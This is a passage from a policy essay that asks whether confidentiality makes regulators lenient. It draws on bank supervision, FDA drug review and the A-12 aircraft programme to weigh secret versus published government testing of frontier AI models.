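The fivefold increase is probably too large. An order that a regulator issued in 1986 and lifted in 1988 left no public trace, so the count for the secret years is too low. Kleymenova and Tomy limited the problem by going back only four years, because orders typically last two to four years. For a later draft, they also collected some orders from 1983 and 1984 by hand at the National Archives. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* gives results from that draft, in which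 the figure for bad loans rose only from 1.48 to 1.75.

### What else changed in 1989

Besides making orders public, FIRREA raised the fines regulators could impose and may have given them more resources. It also came during a crisis that might have made any regulator stricter. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes.

Kleymenova and Tomy tried to account for extra resources in several ways. They found similar results when they left out the years just after the law and looked at 1994 to 1998 instead. They also controlled for each bank's distance from its regulator's nearest office, a rough measure of how much attention the bank got. They still could not completely rule out that extra resources explained part of the change.

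Their later work has a better test. The law applied everywhere, but more people would hear about an order in a county with more newspapers. If regulators worried about their reputations, publicity should have affected them most in those counties, whereas larger fines should have mattered everywhere. According to Chicago Booth, after 1989 regulators were 40 per cent more likely to issue orders in places with higher news circulation, and acted 31 per cent faster. However, the study measured newspapers per person, so a thinly populated county with one paper could score higher than a city with several. The results may therefore partly reflect differences between rural and urban banks.

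Kleymenova and Tomy (2021), in *Observing Enforcement*, also checked whether the savings and loan crisis or competition from those lenders could explain the results, and found that they held up. Together, the findings are fairly good evidence that publicity made bank regulators stricter, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much.

The orders themselves became harder to understand. They were 46 per cent longer, used more boilerplate and required another five and a half years of education to read. Regulators who expect outsiders to read their decisions may write to protect themselves, so a published AI decision could also be less informative than its length suggests.

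### What publicity did to the banks

The banks' fears in 1985 had some basis. Deposits at banks that received an order fell by 3 to 7 per cent more under the public system than under the secret one, depending on which banks Kleymenova and Tomy compared. In the public period, banks with orders lost about 25 per cent of their uninsured deposits relative to similar banks without orders. They also lost 15 per cent of their insured deposits, although insurance protected that money. So some of the decline probably had causes other than depositors' fear, such as banks shrinking to meet the terms of the order.

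Banks that received public orders improved their capital and the quality of their loans. But they were also 36 to 45 per cent more likely to fail than banks that received secret orders, and they failed nearly nine months sooner. It is hard to say whether this was harmful. Closing a hopeless bank sooner can save money, because while it stays open it keeps making losses that the insurance fund may have to cover. But it is a loss when a bank fails that could have recovered in private, and it isn't possible to tell from the study how many failures were of each kind.

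In terms of the earlier calculation, publishing orders raised D, the firm's loss from an adverse finding, because depositors left. It presumably also raised p, the chance of discovery, because outsiders could see which failing banks had never received an order. The higher chance of discovery apparently mattered more in American banking, since regulators issued more orders even though each one hurt the bank more.

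Banks that failed in the secret period were also less likely to have received an order than banks that failed later. Critics of secrecy would expect this. But a public order can help cause a bank to fail, which would make orders look better at predicting failure than they were.

The law left the grades and private notices secret, so a regulator can still avoid publicity by dealing with a bank informally. Some of the additional orders may also have replaced private warnings, which would mean regulators became more formal but not stricter.

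### The same bank under two examiners

Outsiders can't check a secret grade, but they might trust it if different examiners would give the same one. Whether they would is hard to test because American banks can partly choose their regulators. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 while its existing regulators were looking harder at its property appraisals and riskier mortgages. If one agency gives its banks better grades than another does, it may be more lenient, or its banks may be better.

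*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by using a rule that followed a 1994 law. To spare banks with state charters from two examinations a year, federal and state examiners took turns, usually every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. The schedule was fixed in advance, so neither the bank nor the examiners could time a visit to suit the bank's condition. Over many banks and rotations, federal and state examiners should have seen banks in the same average health. Any consistent difference between their grades for the same bank therefore comes from the examiner, or from how the bank responds to that examiner.

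Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62 per cent of downgrades and 69 per cent of downgrades to a grade of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 per cent of upgrades. A typical bank's grade therefore worsened slightly after each federal visit and partly recovered after the next state one. The gap between federal and state grades was widest for management, the grade that depends most on judgement. Some banks seem to have tidied up their accounts before federal visits, which would make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

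States whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and more of their banks could not repay government aid after the 2008 crisis. Banks with a wider gap between their state and federal grades were also more likely to get into serious trouble later. This suggests that the state examiners missed or excused real problems, rather than that the federal examiners were too harsh.

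The study shows how much a bank's grade can depend on which regulator gives it, without the public noticing. Agarwal and colleagues could see the pattern only because they had access to the Federal Reserve's confidential records, and one of them worked at the New York Fed. Federal and state grades were equally secret, so the study doesn't show that secrecy caused the leniency.

Local unemployment explained more of the state examiners' leniency than anything else the researchers tested, which suggests that examiners were reluctant to crack down on banks when the local economy was weak. State agencies with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. The researchers found no support for corruption or the revolving door as a cause.

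Agarwal and colleagues were less sure in a 2012 draft, where they wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), sent them comments that March, and they thank the association for its feedback in the 2013 draft. The change may be partly a matter of definition. An examiner who spares a bank to protect local jobs does what the bank wants, but under Carpenter and Moss's test this isn't capture unless the bank worked to bring it about. Much the same would apply to an official who clears an AI model because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

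A second examiner can help in principle. Hirtle and Kovner cite research that found fewer bad loans in countries where the central bank shares supervision with another agency, perhaps because a bank must then win over two sets of officials. But Agarwal and colleagues found that when a strict and a lenient examiner take turns, the lenient one undoes some of the strict one's work.

### Jobs, fees and lobbying

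The evidence on the revolving door is mixed. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators using CVs posted online. They found more movement both into and out of regulation when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded lenient officials with jobs, departures for industry should instead rise when enforcement is slack. They thought the pattern better fitted a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which people work for a regulator to learn skills that banks will pay for. Strict enforcement would make those skills more valuable, so ambitious staff would have little reason to be lenient.

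But these are averages across states and years, so a few officials who went easy on a future employer wouldn't show up in them. They also exclude anyone who didn't post a CV.

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that in the quarter after a financial firm hired a former regulator, its measured risk fell and it did more to manage risk. The effect was stronger when the person came from an agency that directly monitors firms' risks. A firm hiring for protection would presumably take more risk, so this looks more like hiring for expertise.

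But Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2023), in *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about bank boards. Almost one in three American banks had a director who had worked for or advised a bank regulator, and these banks shifted more of their risk onto the government's safety net, at taxpayers' expense. They attributed this to biased regulators rather than to trading favours or to directors who knew how to evade the rules. This explanation is close to Kwak's idea of cultural capture.

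Both studies could be right. Shive and Forster followed firms just after they hired a former regulator, while Lim and colleagues compared banks that had connections with banks that didn't. A new risk manager from the Fed may well make a bank safer, even if an old colleague on the board makes its examiners more trusting. For AI, a count of people who move between the agencies and the developers would therefore be weak evidence of capture without a record of what they did in each job.

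Fees can also bias an agency, a problem Kisin and Manela (2014) studied in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*. If a bank dislikes its examiners and changes its charter, the old agency may lose the bank's fees. According to Agarwal and colleagues, small banks tend to prefer state charters partly because the fees are lower, and state banking departments often advertise how "accessible" they are. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which Kwak described as courting banks that paid it fees, oversaw Washington Mutual until 2008, when it became the largest bank failure in American history. A congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on slow action, after inconsistent oversight by that office and the FDIC. Such cases fit the theory that fees lead to leniency, but they can't show what the same examiners would have done with a fixed budget.

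The most worrying results concern lobbying. Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, found that regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to take severe enforcement action against banks that lobbied. Those banks later had a 12 per cent higher risk of default and about half the return on assets of other banks. If sound banks were lobbying to tell regulators things they didn't know, the banks that lobbied should have done better than the others. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Lambert concluded that capture fits these results better, but conceded that he couldn't rule out that some of the lobbying was meant to inform regulators.

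Lambert studied the years around the 2008 crisis, when regulators had been publishing enforcement orders for nearly two decades. If Lambert is right, lobbying still mattered even though orders were public. A regulator who decides against an order has nothing to publish, and outsiders can't see the grade that might have justified one. Similarly, in the AI scheme, publishing every delay that officials request would still not reveal the cases in which they should have requested one but didn't.

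The research as a whole is less alarming than Lambert's study alone. Hirtle and Kovner reviewed it and concluded that more recent work suggests capture might not play a large role in bank supervision in the United States and Europe. Both worked at the New York Fed, which supervises banks, so they had some stake in the answer, but the studies of careers and rotation also suggest this. Hirtle and Kovner also warned that the effects of disclosure are difficult to separate from those of other changes in supervision, even for bank stress tests, whose results the Fed has published since 2009.

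### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 shows how long a bank's problems can remain known only to the bank and its examiners. Customers withdrew about $42 billion in one day and had asked for around $100 billion more by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. Most of its deposits were uninsured.

The Federal Reserve published its own review of the failure that April, under Michael Barr, then its head of supervision, and, unusually, released confidential supervisory records with it. These showed that SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. Examiners had criticised its management and its preparations for a sudden loss of deposits. In 2022 they began preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its weaknesses, but they hadn't finished it when the bank collapsed.

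Most of this looks like slow supervision. The review found that supervisors didn't grasp how serious the problems were as the bank grew, and acted too gently on those they found. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The review traced this to a change in policy at the top of the Fed after 2018, not to favours for SVB.

There is some evidence of industry influence, mostly exerted in public. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress in 2015 to exempt banks of its size from stricter rules, and Congress loosened them in 2018. Becker also sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, the regional bank whose examiners supervised SVB, although directors from banks aren't supposed to take part in supervision. Showing that the examiners were captured would require evidence that this influence changed what they did. The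 Fed's review contains no such evidence, but that is only mildly reassuring because the Fed was judging itself.

Publishing the findings might have led depositors to leave earlier and in smaller numbers, or it might only have made the run come sooner. SVB had already disclosed in its accounts about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds, nearly as much as its entire equity, and for months few depositors reacted. But 31 open findings would have been easier to understand than a note in the accounts, and publishing them would have put pressure on the examiners as well as the bank.

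The Fed has since moved towards lighter supervision. In November 2025, under Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, it told examiners in a published set of principles to concentrate on serious financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. That month it also changed how it grades large banks on capital, liquidity and governance, so that a bank with a deficient grade in one of the three can still count as "well managed". SVB's only deficient grade in August 2022 was for governance, so it would have kept that status under the new rule. Neither change made individual banks' grades public.

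### From banks to AI models

The 1989 law is the most useful precedent for AI testing because it made regulators' decisions public but left their examinations secret. In AI, the closest equivalent to an enforcement order is a request to delay a model or restrict its customers. If officials had to publish these requests and responded as bank regulators did, they would act sooner and more often, and might pay too much attention to risks that outsiders already know about.

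The main argument against publishing bank orders, that it could start a run, is much weaker for AI because a developer has no depositors who could withdraw their money in a day. A developer may lose sales or see its share price fall, but a six-week delay doesn't normally destroy a company, and Anthropic announced one itself. Unlike a bank's capital ratio, though, some details of an AI evaluation could help an attacker.

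The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is stronger for AI than for banking. Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and a bank that refuses risks losing its deposit insurance, so bankers have to cooperate even if they dislike publicity. AI developers give testers access voluntarily and could withdraw it if testers published their decisions. Depending on developers for access also gives AI testers more reason to be lenient than bank examiners have.

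Secrecy also hides more in AI testing than in banking. Banks publish accounts every quarter, so outsiders can judge a bank for themselves and ask why its regulator hasn't acted. Researchers can find patterns across thousands of banks that no single case would reveal, but only a few companies make frontier models. When a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund enough, the law requires the regulator's inspector general to investigate what the examiners knew and publish a report. Executive Order 14409 requires no such investigation if a model passes the government's tests and then causes serious harm.

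## Do company data, fees and deadlines bias drug regulators?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies mainly on trials that a drug's maker has designed, paid for and run when it decides whether a new drug may go on sale. Like the officials who test AI models, FDA staff judge a product before launch and depend on the company for much of what they know. In one way they depend on the company more than AI testers do, because AI testers can set their own tasks.

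But a company can't sell a drug without the FDA's approval, whereas Executive Order 14409 rules out any such permit for AI models. When the FDA approves a drug, it also publishes much of its reasoning by posting its staff's medical and statistical reviews on a website called Drugs@FDA. *Methods for the Drug Effectiveness Review Project*, a guide to comparing drugs, warns that the FDA sometimes posts reviews late and that the site generally has nothing on drugs approved before 1997. According to Citeline's *US FDA's Streamlined Drug Approval Packages Shine Less Light On Sponsor Interactions*, the agency has also stopped routinely posting some meeting minutes and correspondence with companies. Those records would be particularly useful for investigating capture because they could show what a company asked for.

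The FDA's refusals were much more secret until 2025. When the agency turns down an application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems and often suggests how to fix them. *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (Clinical Research News, 2015) noted that the FDA usually treated these letters as confidential, while the European Medicines Agency has to publish its reasons for refusing a drug.

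### What companies left out

Peter Lurie could read the FDA's secret letters declining to approve new drugs because he was then an associate commissioner there. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), Lurie and colleagues examined all 61 applications that the FDA's drug centre first answered with such a letter between August 2008 and June 2013. They split the letters and the companies' press releases into separate statements and checked which ones matched.

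| What the FDA told companies | How much of it appeared in press releases |
|---|---|
| 687 statements in all | 93 (14 per cent) |
| 191 statements about whether the drug worked | 30 (16 per cent) |
| 150 statements about safety | 22 (15 per cent) |
| 32 letters that called for a new trial | 19 (59 per cent) |
| 7 letters that reported more deaths among treated patients | 1 |

In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in another 13 the release matched nothing in the letter. The problems were seldom technicalities. Nearly half of the letters contained objections about both safety and effectiveness, and only 13 per cent contained neither kind.

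The count of statements makes the omissions look somewhat worse than they were, because it gives a minor complaint the same weight as a death. The last row of the table is more troubling, although it covers only seven drugs. FDA Law Blog's *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (2015) also criticised the study for not showing how many of the companies had to report to the US financial regulator, or how many of the rejections were important enough to need reporting. A large company may not have to issue a press release to its investors about a minor product.

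Companies disclose even less at an earlier stage, when the FDA finds an application too deficient to review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, also at the FDA, found in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021) that companies had disclosed only 16 of 103 such refusals and 35 of the 644 reasons for them.

Secrecy let companies decide what the public heard about the FDA's unfavourable decisions. These cases don't suggest that it made the FDA lenient, because the agency had turned down every one of these applications. AI developers can also decide what the public hears. For example, the public had only Anthropic's account of what CAISI's researchers thought of Fable's safeguards.

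### The trials that doctors didn't see

Companies can also be selective about which results they publish on drugs the FDA has approved. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published about them. The FDA's records include failed trials because a company must register a trial with the agency in advance if it wants to use the trial to win approval.

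*Effectiveness of antidepressants* describes a sample of 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of them. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, 23 of the 74 trials were missing from the journals, which means that 22 of the 36 trials the FDA had not judged positive were unpublished. As a result, the drugs looked about a third more effective in print than in the full set of trials. The gap varied a lot between drugs. The effect of fluoxetine (Prozac) was 10 per cent smaller in the FDA's data than in the published trials, and that of nefazodone was 41 per cent smaller.

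Some published articles made failed trials look successful. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to Turner's 74. Of the 52 trials in this larger set that the FDA considered negative or questionable, journals published 25. Articles on ten of these reported a positive result by leaving out unfavourable results or changing which result counted as the main one. Articles on another five had a summary that presented the treatment as effective. That left only ten of the 52 that a doctor could have recognised as negative or questionable from the published article.

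*Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* explains that published analyses often ignored patients who had dropped out, perhaps because the drug wasn't working or made them ill. The FDA had better protection against this than the journals did, because the law requires companies to include those patients in the analysis they send to the regulator. But companies still record what happens to their patients, and some recorded suicidal thoughts or even suicide attempts under labels such as "emotional lability", which a regulator who reads only the summary tables could miss.

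The FDA approved all 12 drugs even though about half of the trials weren't positive. A drug with a real but modest effect will fail to show it in some trials, so the approvals don't necessarily show leniency. The case is clearer evidence that doctors and patients can be misled, because they didn't have the full set of results that the FDA had. Researchers could discover the difference only through the FDA's records. If an AI developer published only its more reassuring evaluations, outsiders could learn what was missing only if an agency held the complete set and released it.

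### Publishing the rejection letters

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed releasing complete response letters, but the agency didn't act on the proposal. In July 2025, it published more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA releasing Complete Response Letters for drugs and biologics*. In September, it added 89 letters about drugs it hadn't approved. It also promised to publish new letters soon after sending them, Eglovitch (2025) reported in *FDA to publish CRLs 'promptly' as drugs are rejected*.

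This lasted about seven months. In April 2026, an unnamed drug company petitioned against the policy, arguing that it could expose proprietary information, and the FDA stopped releasing new letters. It confirmed the pause only in July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*, and then posted 14 more letters within days. BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) reported that the administration planned to propose a rule to strengthen the legal basis for the practice. By 12 November the agency appeared to have paused again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

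Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations, according to RAPS's *Expert: FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law*. Another objection is that companies will talk less freely with reviewers, which is also the argument for keeping AI tests confidential. That argument should be weaker for drugs, because a company can't sell a drug without talking to the FDA.

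The most practical objection to publication is the work involved. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who had once favoured publishing the letters, said the obstacle "was never industry objections; it was FDA resources", since someone has to black out the trade secrets. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* argues that this problem remains unsolved. AI testers would have far fewer decisions to redact, but they also have a much smaller budget, and a redaction mistake could reveal a working attack.

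Debevoise & Plimpton's *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026), which appeared just after the releases had stopped, warned that investors could now check a company's statements against the FDA's own words and sue over any difference. Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Pauses Release of New CRL's Following Citizen's Petition* (2026) reported that investors and analysts broadly welcomed the letters, and that some argued they would particularly help smaller companies with less experience of the FDA. Small AI developers make much the same argument for publishing the government's testing framework. But these early reactions don't show whether the FDA's own decisions became stricter, more lenient or more cautious.

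### Fees and deadlines

Before 1992, the FDA had no binding time limit for reviewing a drug, and both companies and patients complained that it was too slow. That year Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. It now aims to decide on 90 per cent of applications within the deadline, which is six months for drugs that offer a significant improvement ("priority" drugs) and ten months for most others. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

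*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a finding by the news organisation ProPublica that industry provided 75 per cent of the FDA's budget for reviewing drugs in 2017, up from 27 per cent in 1993. Congress has to renew the industry fees every five years, so the agency can lose a lot of money if it gets a reputation for late reviews.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether the deadlines affected drug safety. The FDA found mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted them but said the FDA's records also had errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected version, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of 226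 other drugs (Fierce Healthcare's *Spotlight*). The difference is large, but it rests on about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), a longer study, supports this. It first looked at when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, its chances had fallen almost twelvefold. Before 1992, there was no such jump in the sixth month.

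They then compared 337 drugs from the deadline era. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 3.27 times the odds of later needing a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, as other drugs did. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal figure is probably much less precise.

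Difficult drugs might take longer to review and so end up near the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues accounted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's earlier approvals, and compared drugs that were similar on such measures, but they acknowledged that they couldn't rule out every other explanation. It would help to know whether drugs approved after the deadline, presumably the hardest cases, did better than those approved just before it, but the main comparison groups these late approvals with early ones.

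Their explanation for the pattern is that reviewers hurry the last steps because everyone can see a missed deadline and the penalty follows quickly, while a poor decision may not be discovered for years. The FDA consulted its outside advisers on fewer drugs after the deadlines began, and in a 2003 government survey its staff complained of rushing to finish the wording of labels.

This isn't strong evidence of capture. Both companies and patients wanted quick decisions, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged that the deadlines might still do more good than harm. The fees also pay for a faster decision rather than an approval, since the FDA can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug.

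Like these deadlines, the 30-day limit on government access to AI models restricts the time for finding problems, however hard a model is to test, so testers may drop the slowest checks. But it isn't a deadline for a decision. FDA reviewers who run short of time can refuse the drug and send the work back to the company, whereas an AI developer can release its model even if the testers haven't finished. AI testers also lose no fees by being slow, although Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power after the Fable shutdown was a contribution in kind. The AI limit is therefore more likely to cause unfinished tests than hurried approvals. Outsiders couldn't check this by repeating Carpenter's study, because the government doesn't publish when each test began and ended or what the testers found.

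### Advisers and later jobs

The FDA often asks committees of outside experts to vote on a drug, and many of these experts also work with drug companies. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the declared financial interests of 1,379 committee members with 15,739 of their votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

Members with a financial tie only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties (an odds ratio of 1.49). For those who served on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds ratio was 4.97. If a member without ties had a 50 per cent chance of voting for the company, the corresponding chances for these two groups would be about 60 and 83 per cent. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with none.

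That last result is some evidence against cultural capture in this setting. If experts favoured drug companies because they saw themselves as part of the industry, those with the most connections should have been at least as friendly to the companies as the rest. The bias seems to come from attachment to one company. However, companies may choose advisers who already like their drugs, in which case the payments didn't change anyone's vote.

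Biased votes may not change many decisions. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported on research that found that conflicts of interest had little practical effect on the outcome of committees' votes. The FDA also doesn't have to follow its advisers, though it usually does. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that when the two disagreed between 2010 and 2021, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval. The agency also consulted fewer committees over those years. Yet *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, which reviewed several studies, concluded that when the FDA departed from its advisers' recommendations, it was usually more cautious than they were.

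Rules that require advisers to declare their interests when they vote also miss rewards that come later. In one group of 107 doctors who had advised the FDA, 66 later received payments from drug companies.

Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad used LinkedIn and other public records to trace the careers of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. Prasad told The Scientist, in its *Q&A*, that the prospect of such a job "may make you more likely to want to be agreeable".

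The study found no impropriety, and a count of later jobs couldn't show whether those 15 reviewers were more lenient than their colleagues. Drug companies are also an obvious employer for someone who knows how to assess cancer drugs. As with bank regulators, the "schooling" explanation would fit these numbers as well as the explanation that the jobs were a reward for leniency.

A more worrying case is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021 because it reduced brain plaques, not because it clearly helped patients. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* says that officials seem to have worked out this route with the drug's maker, Biogen, despite having told an advisory committee something different. The article calls capture an incomplete explanation but finds that this episode fits it. The public could notice the contradiction because the FDA had already told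 the committee something else. An AI agency that takes no outside advice wouldn't leave that kind of evidence.

### Why familiar companies may get quicker approval

In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter showed that an honest regulator could approve products from large, established companies faster than those from newcomers. Stigler would have suspected from this pattern that the large companies had captured the regulator.

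In Carpenter's account, a drug regulator wants to protect its reputation. Approving a harmful product would damage that reputation, and an approval is hard to reverse, so the regulator keeps studying a product until it is confident enough. Patients press it to hurry, especially when they have no other treatment, and this pressure helps the first company to offer one. The regulator may also need less time with a company whose earlier products it knows well.

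An invented example shows how this last effect can work. A regulator approves a drug once it is at least 97 per cent sure the drug has no hidden danger, and each month of clean results halves the odds that the drug has one. From experience, the regulator thinks 10 per cent of an established company's drugs have a hidden danger. It knows little about a newcomer and assumes 30 per cent. It therefore approves the established company's drug after two months and the newcomer's after four, even if the two drugs are equally safe and nobody has lobbied.

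If the NSA clears one of Anthropic's models faster than a newcomer's, this alone shouldn't count as evidence of capture. The delay still puts the newcomer at a disadvantage, and Carpenter's argument doesn't prove that the FDA or any other agency is honest. An investigator could check whether the products a regulator clears quickly for familiar companies later cause more harm than the rest. We should expect more harm if the regulator is doing those companies favours, but not if it is just better informed about them.

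Carpenter's explanation also depends on someone noticing the regulator's mistakes. The FDA has reason to fear approving a dangerous drug because doctors report the injuries and the public knows the FDA approved it. AI testers have less to fear because outsiders may never trace an attack back to their decision. They may still care what their superiors think, but secrecy weakens the fear of blame that could keep a regulator honest without outside checks.

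### Which findings are about secrecy

Only the research on rejection letters and antidepressant trials is directly about secrecy. It shows that companies' own accounts leave out a lot, which is a good reason to publish official findings, but it didn't test whether secrecy makes regulators lenient. The studies of deadlines, advisers and later jobs are about pressures that would exist whatever the FDA published. Advisers' public votes and the agency's published approvals didn't prevent some of the biases, but did let researchers detect them.

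The FDA's policy changes since 2025 make a more direct test possible. Its staff wrote the letters in the July 2025 release without expecting the public to read them, but from that September they knew a new letter might be published within weeks. Researchers could remove the dates and company names, have independent experts rate how strict, vague and defensive each letter is, and then compare the two sets. They would need to compare letters about similar drugs, and even a clear difference might have another cause, because the agency's leadership also changed during this period.

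## Does secrecy shield defence contractors from scrutiny?

A navy has to judge the progress of an aircraft that it badly wants to own. Only one or two companies may be able to build it, and much of the work may be classified. Bank examiners, by contrast, don't need the banks they grade, and FDA reviewers don't buy the drugs they approve. American security agencies now have a relationship with AI developers similar to the navy's with its contractors, since the NSA both tests frontier models and uses at least one of them.

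A customer in this position has reasons to overlook bad news even if no company tries to influence it. Cancelling a weapon can leave a military service without a replacement for years, and it will embarrass the officials who championed the weapon. Secrecy could make this worse by keeping out people who have no stake in the weapon.

### The A-12

In 1984, the Pentagon told the navy to develop the A-12, a stealthy attack aircraft for its carriers. It was a "special access" programme from the start, so even people with high security clearances needed separate approval to see its records. In January 1988, the navy gave the development contract to a team of McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the contract had a price ceiling of about $4.8 billion, and the companies had to pay for anything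 above it. The first aircraft was due to fly in June 1990.

The companies had too little experience with the composite materials the design needed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) reported that the companies also seemed unwilling to share useful technology, because they were on rival teams competing to build an air force fighter. Officials received at least four warnings about the cost before the companies formally admitted the problem.

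| Date | Source of the warning | Expected cost | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | A navy cost analyst | About $200 million over the ceiling | The programme manager gave his superiors a lower estimate |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's office | $500 million over | The office withdrew its draft after the navy secretary and the Pentagon's head of acquisition disagreed with it |
| March 1990 | Gaylord Christle, a Pentagon cost analyst | At least $1 billion over | The head of acquisition didn't treat it as a serious warning |
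| May 1990 | The two companies, speaking to the programme manager | Very likely over | Navy officers decided not to tell the assistant secretary responsible for acquisition |

One of those officers, Rear Admiral John Calvert, reportedly said he wouldn't bring the assistant secretary a problem without a solution, because "he may give me a solution I may not like".

In December 1989, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of four aircraft programmes, including the A-12. On 26 April 1990, he told Congress that the A-12 would fly by early 1991 and that its development would stay within the ceiling. On 31 May, the navy ordered the first six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day, the companies told the navy that they would miss the first-flight date, exceed the ceiling by more than they could afford and fail to meet some of the specifications.

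Cheney refused to bail the companies out, and the navy cancelled the contract on 7 January 1991, before any A-12 had flown. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that the Pentagon had spent about $3 billion on the programme by then. The navy demanded $1.35 billion back, but a month later the Pentagon agreed to defer repayment until the courts had settled the dispute, partly to preserve the country's defence industry.

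### How much of the failure was due to secrecy

Christle's experience is the best evidence that secrecy did harm. Every quarter, the A-12's cost reports went to the Defense Secretary's office, where staff kept them under special access rules. Christle worked in that office but did not see the reports until March 1990, when a superior asked him to check several secret programmes. He compared the figures with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage and found the overrun in a day or two.

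John Betti, the head of acquisition, later explained that he had seen Christle as a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. But Christle was new to the A-12 because the access rules had kept him away from it, so secrecy both delayed his warning and made it easier to dismiss.

The rules also weakened routine checks. Aviation Week (1990) reported that Navy headquarters didn't get one of the standard performance reports on the A-12, because the computer program that produced it ran in a building without the necessary clearance. In January 1990, Pentagon cost analysts visited the General Dynamics plant and had to give the company their notes for a security review before they left. The company lost one set, then concluded that the notes hadn't contained anything classified. The Inspector General objected to any procedure that gave a contractor control over the work of the officials overseeing it.

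However, many of the people who could have stopped the programme did have access. In November 1990, an inquiry by the navy's deputy general counsel, Chester Paul Beach, concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if officials had operated them properly. Government auditors at both plants skipped essential checks, and the government overpaid the companies by about $227 million, which it later recovered. Cheney attended two briefings at which staff mentioned a possible overrun.

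Secrecy probably explains less of the failure than the navy's wish to protect the aircraft and the companies' optimism. The companies had a financial reason to be optimistic, because the government would have cut their regular payments if they had admitted they would exceed the ceiling. Even if Christle had seen the reports in 1989, Betti might have ignored him then too, as he ignored the comptroller's office. Publishing the reports would have changed more, because members of Congress and independent analysts could then have taken Christle's side.

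General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas shared the profits and losses on a classified contract equally, but in the summer of 1990 General Dynamics reported a $450 million loss on it and McDonnell Douglas reported none. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, noticed the difference and asked the Inspector General to investigate. Congress got this clue by accident, because the secrecy rules didn't cover the companies' accounts. An AI developer's accounts are unlikely to contain a similar clue about a poor result on a hacking test.

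The A-12 also shows a weakness in the argument that cleared overseers can replace publicity. In the earlier calculation, an official who softens a finding risks losing something if an outsider discovers it. The comptroller's office and Christle, both outside the navy, found the overrun, but nobody in the navy suffered for hiding it until the companies confessed. Overseers therefore need both access to the evidence and enough authority to make officials respond.

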